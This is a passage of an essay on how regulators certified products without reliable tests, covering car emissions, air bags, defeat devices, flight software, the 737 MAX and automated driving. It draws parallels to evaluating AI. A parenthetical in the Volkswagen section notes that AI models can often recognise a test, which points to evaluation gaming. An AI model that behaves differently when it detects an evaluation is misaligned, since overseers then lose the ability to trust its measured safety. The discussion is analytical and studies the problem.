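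The arrangement was weakest in the long durability tests, which took place on the manufacturers' premises. In 1972 Ford told EPA that its employees had done unauthorised maintenance on cars during these tests, which would have made the engines look cleaner than those in customers' cars. Ford had to repeat the tests, and in 1973 it paid $7 million in penalties, far more than the $400,000 maximum under the 1966 car safety law.

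### Air bags and the crash-test dummy

Seat belts were required in new cars from 1968, but few people wore them. Around 1970, about 20 to 30% of occupants used a lap belt and at most 5% used both lap and shoulder belts. In July 1969 the car safety agency, soon to be renamed NHTSA, announced that it wanted air bags in new cars by January 1972. The rule it issued in March 1971, a new version of Standard 208, required "passive" protection, meaning protection that works without the occupant doing anything, but did not name a device. After changes to the rule, the deadline for protecting every seat became August 1975. To test a car, a laboratory would drive it into a fixed barrier at 30 mph with dummies on board and read the instruments in their heads and chests.

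Chrysler, Ford, American Motors, Jeep and an association of importers challenged the rule. Judge Peck (1972), in *Chrysler Corporation v. Department of Transportation*, upheld the agency's power to require devices that manufacturers had not yet developed. Otherwise, he reasoned, manufacturers would set the pace of improvement, as they had before the 1966 Act. The agency could make companies spend more on safety than they would have chosen to, but it could not demand the impossible or put a company out of business.

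The companies won their argument about the test. The 1966 Act required every standard to be "stated in objective terms", which Peck took to mean that a compliance test must give identical results under identical conditions, follow a rational and decisive procedure, and depend on instrument readings rather than anyone's opinion. He reasoned that because manufacturers certify their own compliance and face penalties for a wrong certificate, they need to know that the government's test will give the same result as their own.

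Tests with the dummy in Standard 208 could not give that assurance. The agency had taken the dummy from J963, another SAE document. J963 allowed the neck to be very stiff or very flexible, which changed the forces on the head, and it left similar latitude in the chest and skull. Two laboratories could each follow J963 exactly, crash the same model of car and get different results. SAE's subcommittee said that it had written J963 in general terms for a research tool, and that the document could serve only as a guide.

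NHTSA did not really dispute this. It replied that J963 was the best specification available and that a better one was coming. Until then, it would not hold a failed government test against a manufacturer that had passed its own properly run test, if the dummies had caused the difference. Peck called this assurance "illusory" because the agency would decide case by case what had caused the difference. He held that the agency could require a company to invent a safety device, but not to invent the instrument for measuring it at the same time. He struck down the dummy specification and ordered the agency to delay the passive requirement until a reasonable time after it had specified a better dummy.

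Judge William Miller dissented in part. He thought "objective" only meant measurable, so the agency could set the injury limits first, perfect the test later, and require the industry to help develop it. He feared that the majority had postponed a life-saving device indefinitely. His approach would have been faster, but it is hard to see how a company could have certified a car in good faith while the test dummy was still changing.

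NHTSA closed the gap in the specification fairly quickly. In August 1973 it issued a new regulation, Part 572, describing a dummy based largely on a General Motors design. The company had already offered the agency improvements to J963 during the rulemaking. Drawings fixed the dummy's dimensions and materials, and each dummy also had to pass calibration tests. When a technician dropped the head ten inches onto a steel plate, for example, the peak acceleration had to fall between 210 and 260 times that of gravity. Other tests swung the neck on a pendulum and struck the chest with a weighted cylinder. But arguments about repeatability continued, and NHTSA was still answering them in 1984.

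Peck did not resolve the objection that the dummy might be a poor guide to what happens to people. The Part 572 dummy represented a man of average size, and manufacturers designed air bags powerful enough to stop an unbelted man of that size. Those bags could kill a child or a small adult sitting close to them. In 1972 one supplier expected to solve the problem of a child standing near the dashboard soon. By 2008 NHTSA had attributed more than 290 deaths to air bags in low-speed crashes, most of them in cars from before 1998, though air bags had saved many times that number of people. In 2000, after the test had been objective for 27 years, NHTSA added dummies of different sizes to the standard, so that the test covered the people most at risk from air bags.

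### From rescission to a phase-in

Between 1973 and 1975, manufacturers could comply by fitting an ignition interlock, which prevented the car from starting until the people in front had buckled up, and most did. As head of NHTSA, James B. Gregory told Congress that people in these cars wore lap belts more than twice as often as average and shoulder belts at least eight times as often (*Statement of James B. Gregory*, 1976). Drivers hated the interlocks, and in 1974 Congress banned any standard that relied on them.

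That experience made later officials cautious. In 1976 Transportation Secretary William Coleman found air bags feasible and affordable but suspended the requirement because he expected the public to resist. His successor, Brock Adams, reinstated it in 1977, starting with large cars in the 1982 model year and covering all cars by 1984. In 1981, when the car industry was struggling, the Reagan administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it. White (1983), in *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n v. State Farm Mut. Auto. Ins. Co*, counts about 60 official notices in the rule's history to that point.

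NHTSA withdrew the performance standard because it no longer believed that spending $1 billion on automatic seat belts, which wrap around the occupant when the door closes, would make many more people wear a belt. In 1977 the agency had assumed that 60% of new cars would have air bags and the rest automatic belts. But the standard let manufacturers choose the device, and by 1981 they planned to put automatic belts in about 99% of cars. Most would be a kind that owners could detach and leave detached, which might be the least effective option.

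Insurers sued, and in June 1983 the Supreme Court found the withdrawal arbitrary. All nine justices faulted the agency for not considering a requirement for air bags alone. Justice White wrote that if detachable belts did not work, the obvious response was to stop accepting them. The Court also found, by five votes to four, that the agency had dismissed detachable belts too quickly, since a reattached belt keeps working automatically until someone detaches it again. An agency may drop a rule because it is uncertain of the benefits, but it has to explain how the evidence leads to that decision. *State Farm* thus required agencies to justify withdrawing a rule, much as *International Harvester* had required them to justify enforcing one.

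As a result, Secretary Elizabeth Dole issued a new rule in July 1984. The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents in Opposition*, which defended the rule, sets out the timetable. Each manufacturer had to fit passive restraints in 10% of the cars it built in the year from September 1986, 25% the next year, 40% the year after that, and all cars from September 1989. During the phase-in, a car that protected the driver by any means other than an automatic belt, such as an air bag, counted as one and a half cars towards the quota. The requirement would lapse if, by April 1989, states with two-thirds of the population had passed seat belt laws that met federal conditions. Many states passed laws, but too few of those laws met the conditions, so the requirement stayed.

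Dole decided against requiring air bags in every car. They gave little protection in rollovers and might harm small children, and many people distrusted them. The cost was also disputed. The government estimated $320 a car, and manufacturers estimated $800. Gregory had told Congress in 1976 that the agency got its cost figures mainly from the industry, and that these tended to be high because companies priced the equipment as an addition to an existing design and wrote off their tooling quickly.

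There was also very little experience with air bags on the road. NHTSA's *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard; Occupant Crash Protection* (1984) lists about 11,000 General Motors cars with air bags from the mid-1970s, 831 Ford Mercurys and a few Volvos. By 1984 only Mercedes-Benz sold cars with air bags in the United States. The government had ordered 5,000 Fords with air bags for its own fleet, using its purchasing power as it had in 1965. A 10% quota would put far more air bags on the road while limiting any failures to a small share of cars.

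Most manufacturers met the first quotas with automatic belts, which many drivers disliked. Chrysler, which had sued to stop the 1971 rule, made driver's air bags standard on its American-built cars by 1990, and competitors followed. The agency gave manufacturers until 1993 to add passive protection on the passenger side in cars with a driver's air bag. In 1991 Congress required air bags specifically. The U.S. Code's *Automatic occupant crash protection and seat belt use* applies the requirement to every car built after August 1997, 28 years after the agency first proposed air bags.

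### Did the deadlines work?

Exhaust limits provide the strongest case for fixed deadlines. In 1970 no carmaker had a catalytic converter ready for mass production, and five years later most new American cars had one. Oil companies also had to supply unleaded petrol, because lead ruins the catalyst, and EPA required it to be generally available by July 1974. The two industries probably would not have made that change together without a date to work towards. When EPA postponed a limit, an interim limit applied, and each interim limit was at least as strict as the one before.

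The record can also support the opposite conclusion. None of the three original emission deadlines held, and the air bag deadline moved so often that a company could reasonably expect another delay. (The European Union has since postponed parts of its AI Act.) A company that expects a postponement has less reason to invest, and if every company delays investing, the postponement becomes unavoidable. The sanction made this worse, because stopping General Motors from selling cars would have been so disastrous that the threat was barely credible, and the companies knew it.

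The 1984 phase-in dealt with some of these problems. The government could fine a manufacturer that missed a 10% quota without shutting down the industry, so the threat to enforce the early steps was believable. The extra credit also rewarded the company that moved first, whereas the 1975 emission deadline had threatened to leave it worse off. But the phase-in came after 15 years of argument and crash testing, with a specified dummy and two devices that already worked. The schedule doesn't deserve all the credit for the better result, because the 1984 quotas mainly had to spread an existing technology, while the 1970 emission limits had to bring one into mass production.

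### Defeat devices

When the test is fixed, a manufacturer and a regulator can compare results, but the manufacturer also knows exactly what the car will be doing when the regulator measures it. It can then install a defeat device, a part or software that weakens the emission controls in conditions the test does not cover. Manufacturers had a motive to do this, because running the controls at full strength could reduce power, raise fuel consumption or wear the controls out sooner.

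Early defeat devices were simple switches. EPA ran its emissions test between 68 and 86 °F (20 to 30 °C), and some cars of the early 1970s had temperature sensors that turned down the emission controls in colder air. EPA told manufacturers in 1972 to stop using such devices. Volkswagen paid $120,000 in 1974 to settle a complaint that it had not disclosed temperature switches on about 25,000 cars.

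Electronic engine controls made it easier to build engines that ran cleaner in the test than on the road, and made the practice harder to detect. General Motors agreed in 1995 to recall 470,000 Cadillacs whose engine computers enriched the fuel mixture when the heating or air conditioning was on, raising carbon monoxide to as much as three times the limit. The test was always run with both off. In 1998 seven makers of heavy diesel engines paid $83.4 million in penalties, then a record, over software that switched to a dirtier, more fuel-efficient setting during steady motorway driving. As part of that settlement, engineers at West Virginia University developed portable equipment for measuring a lorry's exhaust on the road.

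West Virginia University also caught Volkswagen exceeding emission limits. The International Council on Clean Transportation, a non-profit research group, hired the university's team because it expected the American versions of diesel cars to show European regulators that diesel could be clean. In 2013 the team put portable analysers in three diesel cars and drove them around California, and took one, a Volkswagen Passat, to Seattle and back. On the road, the Passat emitted 5 to 20 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, and a Volkswagen Jetta 15 to 35 times. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within the limit. Both Volkswagens passed the standard laboratory test at the California Air Resources Board, the state's regulator.

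The team published its results in May 2014 without explaining the difference. Volkswagen blamed technical faults and unusual driving conditions, and recalled the cars for a software update. California retested them in 2015 and found that the update had done little. The regulators then told Volkswagen they would not certify its 2016 diesels until it could account for the results, and in September 2015 the company admitted that the cars contained a defeat device. The software used the position of the steering wheel, the speed, the running time of the engine and the air pressure to recognise the official test, and turned the emission controls fully on only during the test. (Evaluators of AI models now face a related difficulty, because the models can often recognise a test.) About 480,000 cars in the United States had the software, and some 11 million worldwide.

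EPA had a laboratory, a precise limit and the power to refuse a certificate, yet it passed these cars for about six years. Repeating the same test would not have helped, because Volkswagen had programmed the cars to recognise it. They were exposed when people outside both the company and the agency measured their emissions in other conditions. Even then, Volkswagen did not explain the results until EPA used its power to refuse a certificate.

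Within a week of making the case public, EPA told all manufacturers that it would add tests to the standard ones without disclosing what they were. The European Union required an on-road test for new models from September 2017. It initially allowed diesels to emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides in that test.

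## 1982 to 2020: certifying aircraft software by its process

An official exhaust test takes less than an hour of driving and directly measures the emissions that the law limits, although Volkswagen found a way to cheat. No comparable test exists for flight software, because its dangerous failures must be so rare that nobody can run the software long enough to confirm that they are that rare. Aviation regulators therefore accept evidence about how a company specified, wrote and checked its software. In the United States, the company's own employees approve much of that evidence on the regulator's behalf.

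### Three billion hours without a failure

American rules require any failure that would prevent an airliner from flying on and landing safely to be "extremely improbable", which the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) puts at about one in a billion per flight hour. *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software* (Rushby, 2011) explains the number. A hundred aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulate about 10 million hours. If each aircraft could fail catastrophically in 100 ways, and none of these failures should occur in the life of the fleet, each can happen at most about once in a billion hours.

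Suppose that software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour. The probability that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). After a test with no failures, the usual upper bound on λ is the rate at which so clean a run would happen only 5% of the time:

e^(−λT) = 0.05, so λ = ln 20 / T ≈ 3/T

To support a claim of one failure in a billion hours, the software must therefore run for three billion hours without failing. That is about 340,000 years on one aircraft, or the working lives of 300 of Rushby's fleets. *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software* (Ladkin, 2015) gives the multiple as 3 for 95% confidence and 4.6 for 99%.

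In 1993, two NASA engineers, Butler and Finelli, set out the problem in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They took a target ten times stricter, a one-in-a-billion chance of failure over a ten-hour flight, and calculated that 10,000 copies of the software running around the clock would take an average of 114 years to produce one failure.

They also examined two shortcuts. A company could fix bugs as they appear and extrapolate from the falling failure rate. In one experimental program, the trend implied that engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and that the last would take about 340,000 years to appear. Alternatively, three teams could each write a version of the program, and the aircraft could follow the majority. If each version independently fails once in a million runs, two will fail together only about three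 times in a trillion. But when Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs, the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, presumably because programmers find the same things difficult. An experiment also can't establish independence for very reliable software. If joint failures occurred once in ten million hours, a century of testing would probably reveal none, even though the system would be far less reliable than the target requires.

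The 3/T formula also depends on conditions that are hard to meet. Future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs, the testers must notice every failure, and no unrecorded factor can affect the result. Ladkin describes software whose developer assured assessors that it did not depend on satellite navigation signals. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working properly.

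The same arithmetic applies to testing AI models, with prompts in place of hours. A run of 3,000 prompts without a dangerous answer supports a claim that fewer than one in 1,000 answers will be dangerous. That claim holds only if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, and someone trying to extract a dangerous answer will deliberately write prompts that don't.

Butler and Finelli concluded that regulators had to either relax the requirement or stop expecting an experiment to prove that software met it. Aviation regulators kept the numerical requirement but gave up on measuring software against it.

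### What DO-178 requires

The alternative was DO-178, which RTCA first published in 1982. RTCA is a private American standards body whose committees include manufacturers and regulators. It revised DO-178 in 1985, rewrote it in 1992 as DO-178B and, with its European counterpart EUROCAE, completed the current version, DO-178C, in 2011. The FAA accepts compliance as one way, though not the only way, to get software approved.

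The standard sorts software by the worst effect that its failure could have on the aircraft:

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Guideline rate per flight hour | Objectives in DO-178B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | 1 in a billion | 66 |
| B | Hazardous | 1 in 10 million | 65 |
| C | Major | 1 in 100,000 | 57 |
| D | Minor | May exceed 1 in 100,000 | 28 |
| E | None | No limit | 0 |

An objective is something the company must show it has done, such as reviewing the requirements or controlling changes to the code. At the higher levels, someone other than the developer must do more of the checks.

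Much of the work is traceability. The company links each requirement for the aircraft system to a software requirement, then to a more detailed one, then to the code and the tests. A reviewer can pick any line of code and find out why it exists, or pick any requirement and find the test for it.

Engineers must derive their tests from the requirements and then measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests exercise. At Level A they must also show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. If software deploys the thrust reversers only when the aircraft is on the ground and the pilot has selected reverse, three tests are enough: both conditions true, then each one false in turn. A decision with ten conditions may need only 11 tests, whereas testing every combination would take 1,024. Code that no test reaches suggests that the engineers missed a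 test, left out a requirement or wrote something the aircraft does not need.

All this gives good evidence that the software does what its requirements specify, but it does not establish that the requirements are safe. *Explicate '78* (Holloway and Graydon, 2018), a NASA study for the FAA, reconstructed the argument that DO-178C leaves unstated and found that it relies on a separate safety assessment for both the requirements and the software level. If the assessment gets a requirement wrong, a company can follow DO-178C perfectly and still implement the mistake. Rushby found that essentially all the known failures of flight software came from bad requirements, and none from programming errors.

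The standard does not establish the failure rate either. Level A has only one more objective than Level B, along with more independent checking, yet the tolerable failure rate is a hundred times lower. Rushby's way of making sense of this is to treat the extra work as raising the chance that the software contains no dangerous fault at all:

P(failure) ≤ P(software is imperfect) × P(failure, if imperfect)

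Nuclear regulators assume that the software is imperfect and test it to limit the probability that it will fail. Aircraft certification in effect assumes that imperfect software will fail, so the whole one-in-a-billion claim depends on the probability that the software is imperfect. Rushby doubted that this probability was low enough. Judging by incidents in service, he put the actual failure rate at perhaps one in ten million hours or worse. He thought DO-178B might leave about a 1 in 10,000 chance of a dangerous fault, with ordinary system testing accounting for the rest of the reduction in risk.

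Littlewood and Strigini had made a harsher criticism around 1990, that the industry set a target it could not verify and then certified software by some other, insufficient method (*Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, 2011). Twenty years later they complained that defenders of DO-178B were citing the impossibility of proof to justify the standard, and that hardly anyone was collecting evidence of how well the recommended practices worked. Rushby, in a slide from *Scientific Certification*, described the attitude behind such standards as "we'll show how hard we've tried".

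Still, Rushby wrote in 2011 that no crash in passenger service had been blamed on a software error. He partly credited DO-178B, along with thorough accident investigations, a few experienced manufacturers with a culture of safety, and the 10 to 20 years between generations of aircraft. A 2026 proposal would base AI regulation on aviation's, but AI developers release new models every few months and have much less experience to draw on.

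### Negotiating the rules for a new design

When a design has features that the existing rules did not foresee, the FAA can write special conditions, which are binding requirements for that design, meant to make it as safe as the ordinary rules would. The FAA's *Standardized Procedures for Usage of Issue Papers* (2014) describes the process. FAA specialists and the company identify the difficulty early, and an FAA office drafts an issue paper, which records the problem, each side's position and the resolution. After a central technical office agrees to the wording, the FAA publishes the proposed condition for comment. The agency introduced issue papers because it had been settling such matters by letter and conversation, and disputes kept surfacing late in a project.

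This engineering exchange concerns a single product, but the results can accumulate across products. The FAA treats repeated use of the same issue paper as a sign that it is ready to issue general guidance. Its *Transport Issues List* (2026) invites applicants to propose conditions like those the FAA has recently applied to the same feature on other aircraft, including features of electronic flight controls.

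The Boeing 787's batteries show how the process can fail even when the requirement is sound. In 2004 Boeing told the FAA that it planned to use lithium-ion batteries, which the existing rules did not adequately cover. The FAA issued nine special requirements in 2007. One required the design to rule out "self-sustaining, uncontrolled increases in temperature or pressure". According to the *Safety Recommendation* (2014) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation board, Boeing and the FAA both believed that only overcharging could cause such an increase.

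The battery's manufacturer had driven a nail through one cell to short-circuit it. That cell vented smoke but the others did not overheat, so the compliance plan that Boeing proposed and the FAA approved included no test for an internal short circuit. On 7 January 2013 a battery caught fire in a 787 parked in Boston, and nine days later another 787 made an emergency landing in Japan. The NTSB later repeated the nail test at the battery's maximum operating temperature, and every cell overheated. In a second test it connected the battery to an electrical ground, roughly as on the aircraft, and found arcing inside the case. The manufacturer had tested neither condition. In its final report, quoted by FlightGlobal, the NTSB faulted Boeing for the design and the FAA for failing to notice the deficiency.

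### The 737 MAX

The FAA has long appointed company engineers to check compliance on its behalf. From 2009 a broader authorisation let Boeing select and manage its own unit of such employees. By the late 2010s the unit had about 1,500 members, and the FAA office that supervised it had about 45 staff.

The 737 MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, mounted further forward, which changed how it handled with its nose high. Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal tail. At first MCAS worked only at high speed and could move the tail by up to 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees per activation, and the software could activate repeatedly.

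The FAA had delegated approval of the safety assessment that covered MCAS. Key FAA engineers did not learn of the larger limit until after the first crash. Boeing's chief technical pilot also asked the FAA's training specialists to leave MCAS out of the pilots' manual, and they agreed without knowing that it now worked at low speed. In a 2021 settlement with the Department of Justice, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived those specialists.

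MCAS relied on a single sensor for the aircraft's angle to the airflow, although every 737 MAX had two. The House Transportation Committee's *Aircraft Certification Reform and Accountability Act Fact Sheet* (2020) says this violated an FAA requirement. Boeing had classed unintended activation in normal flight as "major", two steps below catastrophic, because it expected pilots to recognise and counter the problem quickly. According to Business Jet Traveler, federal guidelines assumed they would respond within four seconds. In a Boeing simulator session in 2012, a test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond and judged the result catastrophic.

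On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS on a Lion Air 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, and the plane crashed into the sea. The FAA then estimated that the 737 MAX fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if nothing changed, but it let the fleet keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix. An Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed on 10 March 2019. The two accidents killed 346 people, and regulators grounded the fleet for 20 months.

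The software had behaved as Boeing specified. Process assurance under DO-178 could not have caught the mistake, because the requirement and the severity rating both came from the safety assessment. A sceptical outside review of that assessment might have caught it, but the FAA had delegated the review to Boeing.

*Boeing, FAA failures to blame for 737 MAX crashes* (Shepardson, 2020) reports that an 18-month investigation by the House committee's Democratic majority blamed the crashes on faulty assumptions by Boeing's engineers, secrecy by its managers and failures by the FAA. The investigators also found that some employees acting for the FAA had known of problems and not reported them. According to Business Jet Traveler, one raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016, including about repeated activation of MCAS, but did not pass them to the agency. In 2019, an international panel of regulators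 had concluded that the FAA knew too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

In December 2020 Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which kept delegation but restricted it. Manufacturers must now disclose safety-critical information to the FAA, including details of any system that can move the flight controls without a command from the pilot. The FAA must approve each employee a manufacturer chooses to act on the FAA's behalf. Before delegating findings on a critical new feature, it must also review the assumptions behind that feature, including those about pilots' reactions. Managers who interfere with the employees acting for the FAA face penalties. An expert panel set up under the Act reported in 2024 that Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation against these employees, but that some remained, particularly over pay and furloughs.

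### The case for delegation

Company employees often know a system better than any outside reviewer could. Rushby argued that they could also follow it throughout development and provide far more labour than the regulator could. He worried about suppliers who relied on outside consultants instead. The FAA's acting head told the Senate in 2019 that ending delegation would take roughly 10,000 more staff and $1.8 billion. The agency had an interest in giving a high estimate, but even a fraction of that staff would be hard to recruit from an industry that pays better. A committee appointed by the Transportation Secretary endorsed delegation in January 2020. Defenders also point out that American airlines had one passenger death in an accident in the ten years after February 2009, under much the same system.

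The 737 MAX evidence partly supports them. A Boeing employee acting for the FAA spotted a serious problem with MCAS, which suggests that the expertise was there. But the FAA itself had too few people close to the project to find out independently. Delegation can make up for a shortage of inspectors, but the regulator still needs enough staff and information of its own to question what the company's employees report or fail to report.

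### Machine learning

Machine learning undermines the methods DO-178 relies on. Nobody can write a requirement that lists every arrangement of pixels that shows a runway, so engineers train a neural network on examples. The network's behaviour depends on millions of numbers, none of which traces to a requirement. Structural coverage also reveals little, because the code mostly repeats the same arithmetic, so a few test images can exercise nearly all of it.

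In 2019 SAE, the engineers' society, and EUROCAE formed a joint committee (G-34/WG-114) to write a standard. Its first report, SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), set out where existing standards fell short and what a new one would need. In August 2025 SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) told an FAA meeting that they aimed to publish the standard, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in America, in June 2026. They missed that date, and EUROCAE's *WG-114* page lists the document as a draft with a new target of 31 December 2026. Supporting guidance and a separate study of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, are due in June 2027.

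Regulators have started with the easier cases. The FAA's 2024 roadmap separates systems that stop learning before use from those that keep learning in service, and favours gaining experience with low-risk uses first. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency began with software that assists or works alongside a pilot, leaving more autonomous systems for later. In November 2025 it published its first proposed rules on trustworthy AI for comment.

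## 2016 to 2026: rules for automated driving

Automated driving is the first AI product for which regulators have had to write safety rules without an accepted performance test. An automated driving system does all the driving, at least on certain roads and in certain weather, so nobody in the car has to watch the road. It relies on neural networks, which are as hard to certify in cars as in aircraft. Robotaxis have carried passengers through American cities for years, but no federal standard yet covers how they drive.

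Crash records can substitute for a test, but they accumulate slowly. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock, researchers at the RAND Corporation, used the same 3/T arithmetic that applies to flight software to calculate that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to support a claim that its death rate is no higher than the American average of about 1.09 per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 mph would need about twelve and a half years. By then the company would have replaced the software many times and would have to argue that the old versions' miles still counted. Injuries are far more common than deaths, so a large operator such as Waymo, whose cars have driven well over 100 million miles without a driver, can compare its injury rate with that of human drivers much sooner, though a regulator cannot ask for that evidence before a company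 has started operating.

### Automatic emergency braking

Regulators had an easier start with automatic emergency braking, a single function that applies the brakes when a car is about to hit something and the driver has not reacted. In 2016 NHTSA and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, brokered a voluntary commitment. Twenty carmakers promised to fit the technology to at least 95% of their lighter vehicles by 2023 and of all their vehicles up to 10,000 pounds by 2026. NHTSA expected the commitment to make the technology standard three years sooner than a regulation could.

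The carmakers kept the promise, but the test was easy. According to IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026), a system qualified if it slowed the car by at least 10 mph in one of two tests, run at 12 and 25 mph, or by 5 mph in both. A car that approached the target at 25 mph and hit it at 15 mph therefore passed.

Even modest systems reduced crashes. In 2017 Jessica Cicchino of IIHS found that cars with a collision warning and automatic braking ran into the vehicle ahead about half as often as the same models without them. Her 2022 study of systems that detect pedestrians found about 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but no evidence of a benefit on unlit roads at night. Most pedestrian deaths in the United States happen in the dark. IIHS president David Harkey told Carrier Management (2024) that this research was why IIHS had asked NHTSA to require the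 systems to work at night.

Congress ordered a binding standard in 2021, and NHTSA issued it as Standard 127 in May 2024. Cars must avoid any contact with a vehicle ahead in tests at up to 62 mph, a speed at which a car has about six times the energy it has at 25 mph. They must also detect pedestrians in daylight and darkness. The brakes must come on automatically at up to 90 mph for a vehicle ahead. For a pedestrian, they must do so at up to 45 mph, according to *Feds Want to Delay Critical Automatic Emergency Braking Tech in New Cars* (Perez, 2026). Large carmakers had until September 2029 to comply, a delay that Harkey called unnecessary.

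Carmakers objected that available technology could not reliably avoid contact at 62 mph. NHTSA made small changes in response to their petitions, including correcting an error in the test in which a pedestrian steps out from behind an obstruction (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024). In January 2025 the carmakers' trade group, the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, asked a federal appeals court to review the rule. The court has put the case on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127* (Harris, Cheatum and Brown, 2026).

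On 24 November 2026 NHTSA proposed moving the deadline to September 2031. The proposal is open for comment for 60 days, and 2029 remains the legal deadline for now, despite the title of NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*. Jonathan Morrison, who heads the agency, said the technology had not progressed as much as expected. In preliminary tests, 2025 models did not consistently avoid contact at high speed or in poor light. The agency is also asking for data on false alarms, since unnecessary hard braking can cause a crash.

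When EPA postponed the exhaust limits of the 1970s, it set interim limits. NHTSA's announcement includes none, so the voluntary test of 2016 could be the only agreed minimum until 2031. Safety ratings push carmakers beyond that minimum, and IIHS now tests at higher speeds and at night. But Claims Journal's *NHTSA Agrees to Industry Request to Delay New Car Rating Updates* (2025) reports that NHTSA delayed its own tougher ratings by a year after carmakers complained that it had not published the pedestrian test procedures.

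### Crash reports in place of a test

NHTSA had no test to adopt for complete driving systems, so it began collecting evidence from the road. In June 2021 it issued a Standing General Order that requires dozens of manufacturers, developers and operators to report crashes involving automated driving systems or "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises. A company must report a crash if the system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact and the crash was serious enough, for example because someone died or an air bag went off. Operators of automated driving systems must also report many minor collisions.

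Before the order, NHTSA heard about such crashes from the press, the police or companies that chose to report them, much as it had in the 1960s. The order gives it regular reports, which it can follow up with questions, an investigation or a recall without needing a driving standard.

In 2025 the agency narrowed the order. Companies no longer have to file duplicate reports of the same crash, or monthly statements when they have nothing to report. The agency also stopped requiring reports of some types of crash that seldom led to action. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), companies reported 517 crashes involving automated driving and 787 involving driver assistance from June to the end of 2025. By July 2026 the agency's follow-up had contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls.

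The two totals do not show which technology is safer. The order does not collect the miles driven, so nobody can turn the counts into rates. A robotaxi operator also monitors its fleet and knows about nearly every scrape, while a carmaker may never learn that a customer crashed with driver assistance on. A report also does not mean that the system was at fault. The investigations are better evidence that the order works. In May 2026 NHTSA opened one into Avride, which was testing in Texas, after reviewing the company's reports and footage of several incidents. The law firm Covington (2026) quotes the agency's finding that each crash raised doubts about a particular skill, such as changing lanes or responding to an object partly blocking the lane.

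The order also misses dangerous driving that doesn't end in a crash. Waymo's cars repeatedly failed to slow or stop for school buses (Transport Topics, *NHTSA takes aim at autonomous car mishaps in rulemaking push*, 2026). A robotaxi that passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone generates no crash report, so regulators depend on someone else to notice it.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body in which governments agree on vehicle rules, adopted two closely related texts on automated driving. The United States, China, Japan and the European Union all voted in favour. One text is a global technical regulation, which countries are expected to work into their own law. The other, UN Regulation No. 185, is for countries that approve each type of vehicle before sale and accept one another's approvals. (The European Union had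 already laid down its own approval procedure for fully automated vehicles in the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022).)

Both texts require the system to perform the whole driving task safely. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA Adopts Draft Global Regulation on Automated Driving Systems* reports that the draft's benchmark was a "competent and careful human driver", which nobody can measure as they would a stopping distance. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the texts rely more on management, argument and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests, according to a session report on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

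| Part | What the manufacturer must do | What an approval authority does under No. 185 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety management system | Run processes for finding and reducing risks throughout the system's life | Audits the processes |
| Test environment | Show that its simulations, track tests and road tests give credible results | Assesses the evidence and runs tests to confirm it |
| Safety case | Argue, with evidence, that the system is safe where it will drive | Judges whether the argument holds |
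| Monitoring after deployment | Track how the vehicles perform and report problems | Reviews the reports |

Who does the checking is different in countries that use only the global text. AUTOCRYPT, a supplier of vehicle security software, explains in *The UN GTR for ADS* that these countries can apply the text through national approval or self-certification. Under self-certification, nobody outside the company would have to judge any of the four parts before the vehicle went on sale.

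Type approval also has a weakness. At a January 2026 meeting recorded in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), Switzerland asked whether the rules on an authority's competence would also bind authorities that only accept a foreign approval. The British delegate answered that they bind only the authority granting it. Small countries therefore don't have to build up expertise, but one lenient authority could admit a vehicle to many markets.

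### How a safety case works

A safety case is a written argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use, with evidence for each step. Suppose a company wants to run driverless taxis in one city, on roads with speed limits of up to 45 mph. Its main claim is that the taxis are safe enough to operate there. Narrower claims support it: the taxi handles ordinary traffic, it copes when other people drive badly, it stops safely if a sensor fails, and the company will notice if any of this proves wrong.

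The company then has to support each claim. It might simulate thousands of near-collisions, repeat a sample on a test track to see whether the simulator predicted them correctly, and compare both with records from the road. *UN automated driving regulation*, a summary by the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that no single method is sufficient under the UN rules. An assessor looks for the step in the company's argument that would fail. If the company has never compared its simulator with real driving in heavy rain, the simulations cannot support a claim that covers those conditions. The company must then collect the missing data or keep its taxis off the road in heavy rain.

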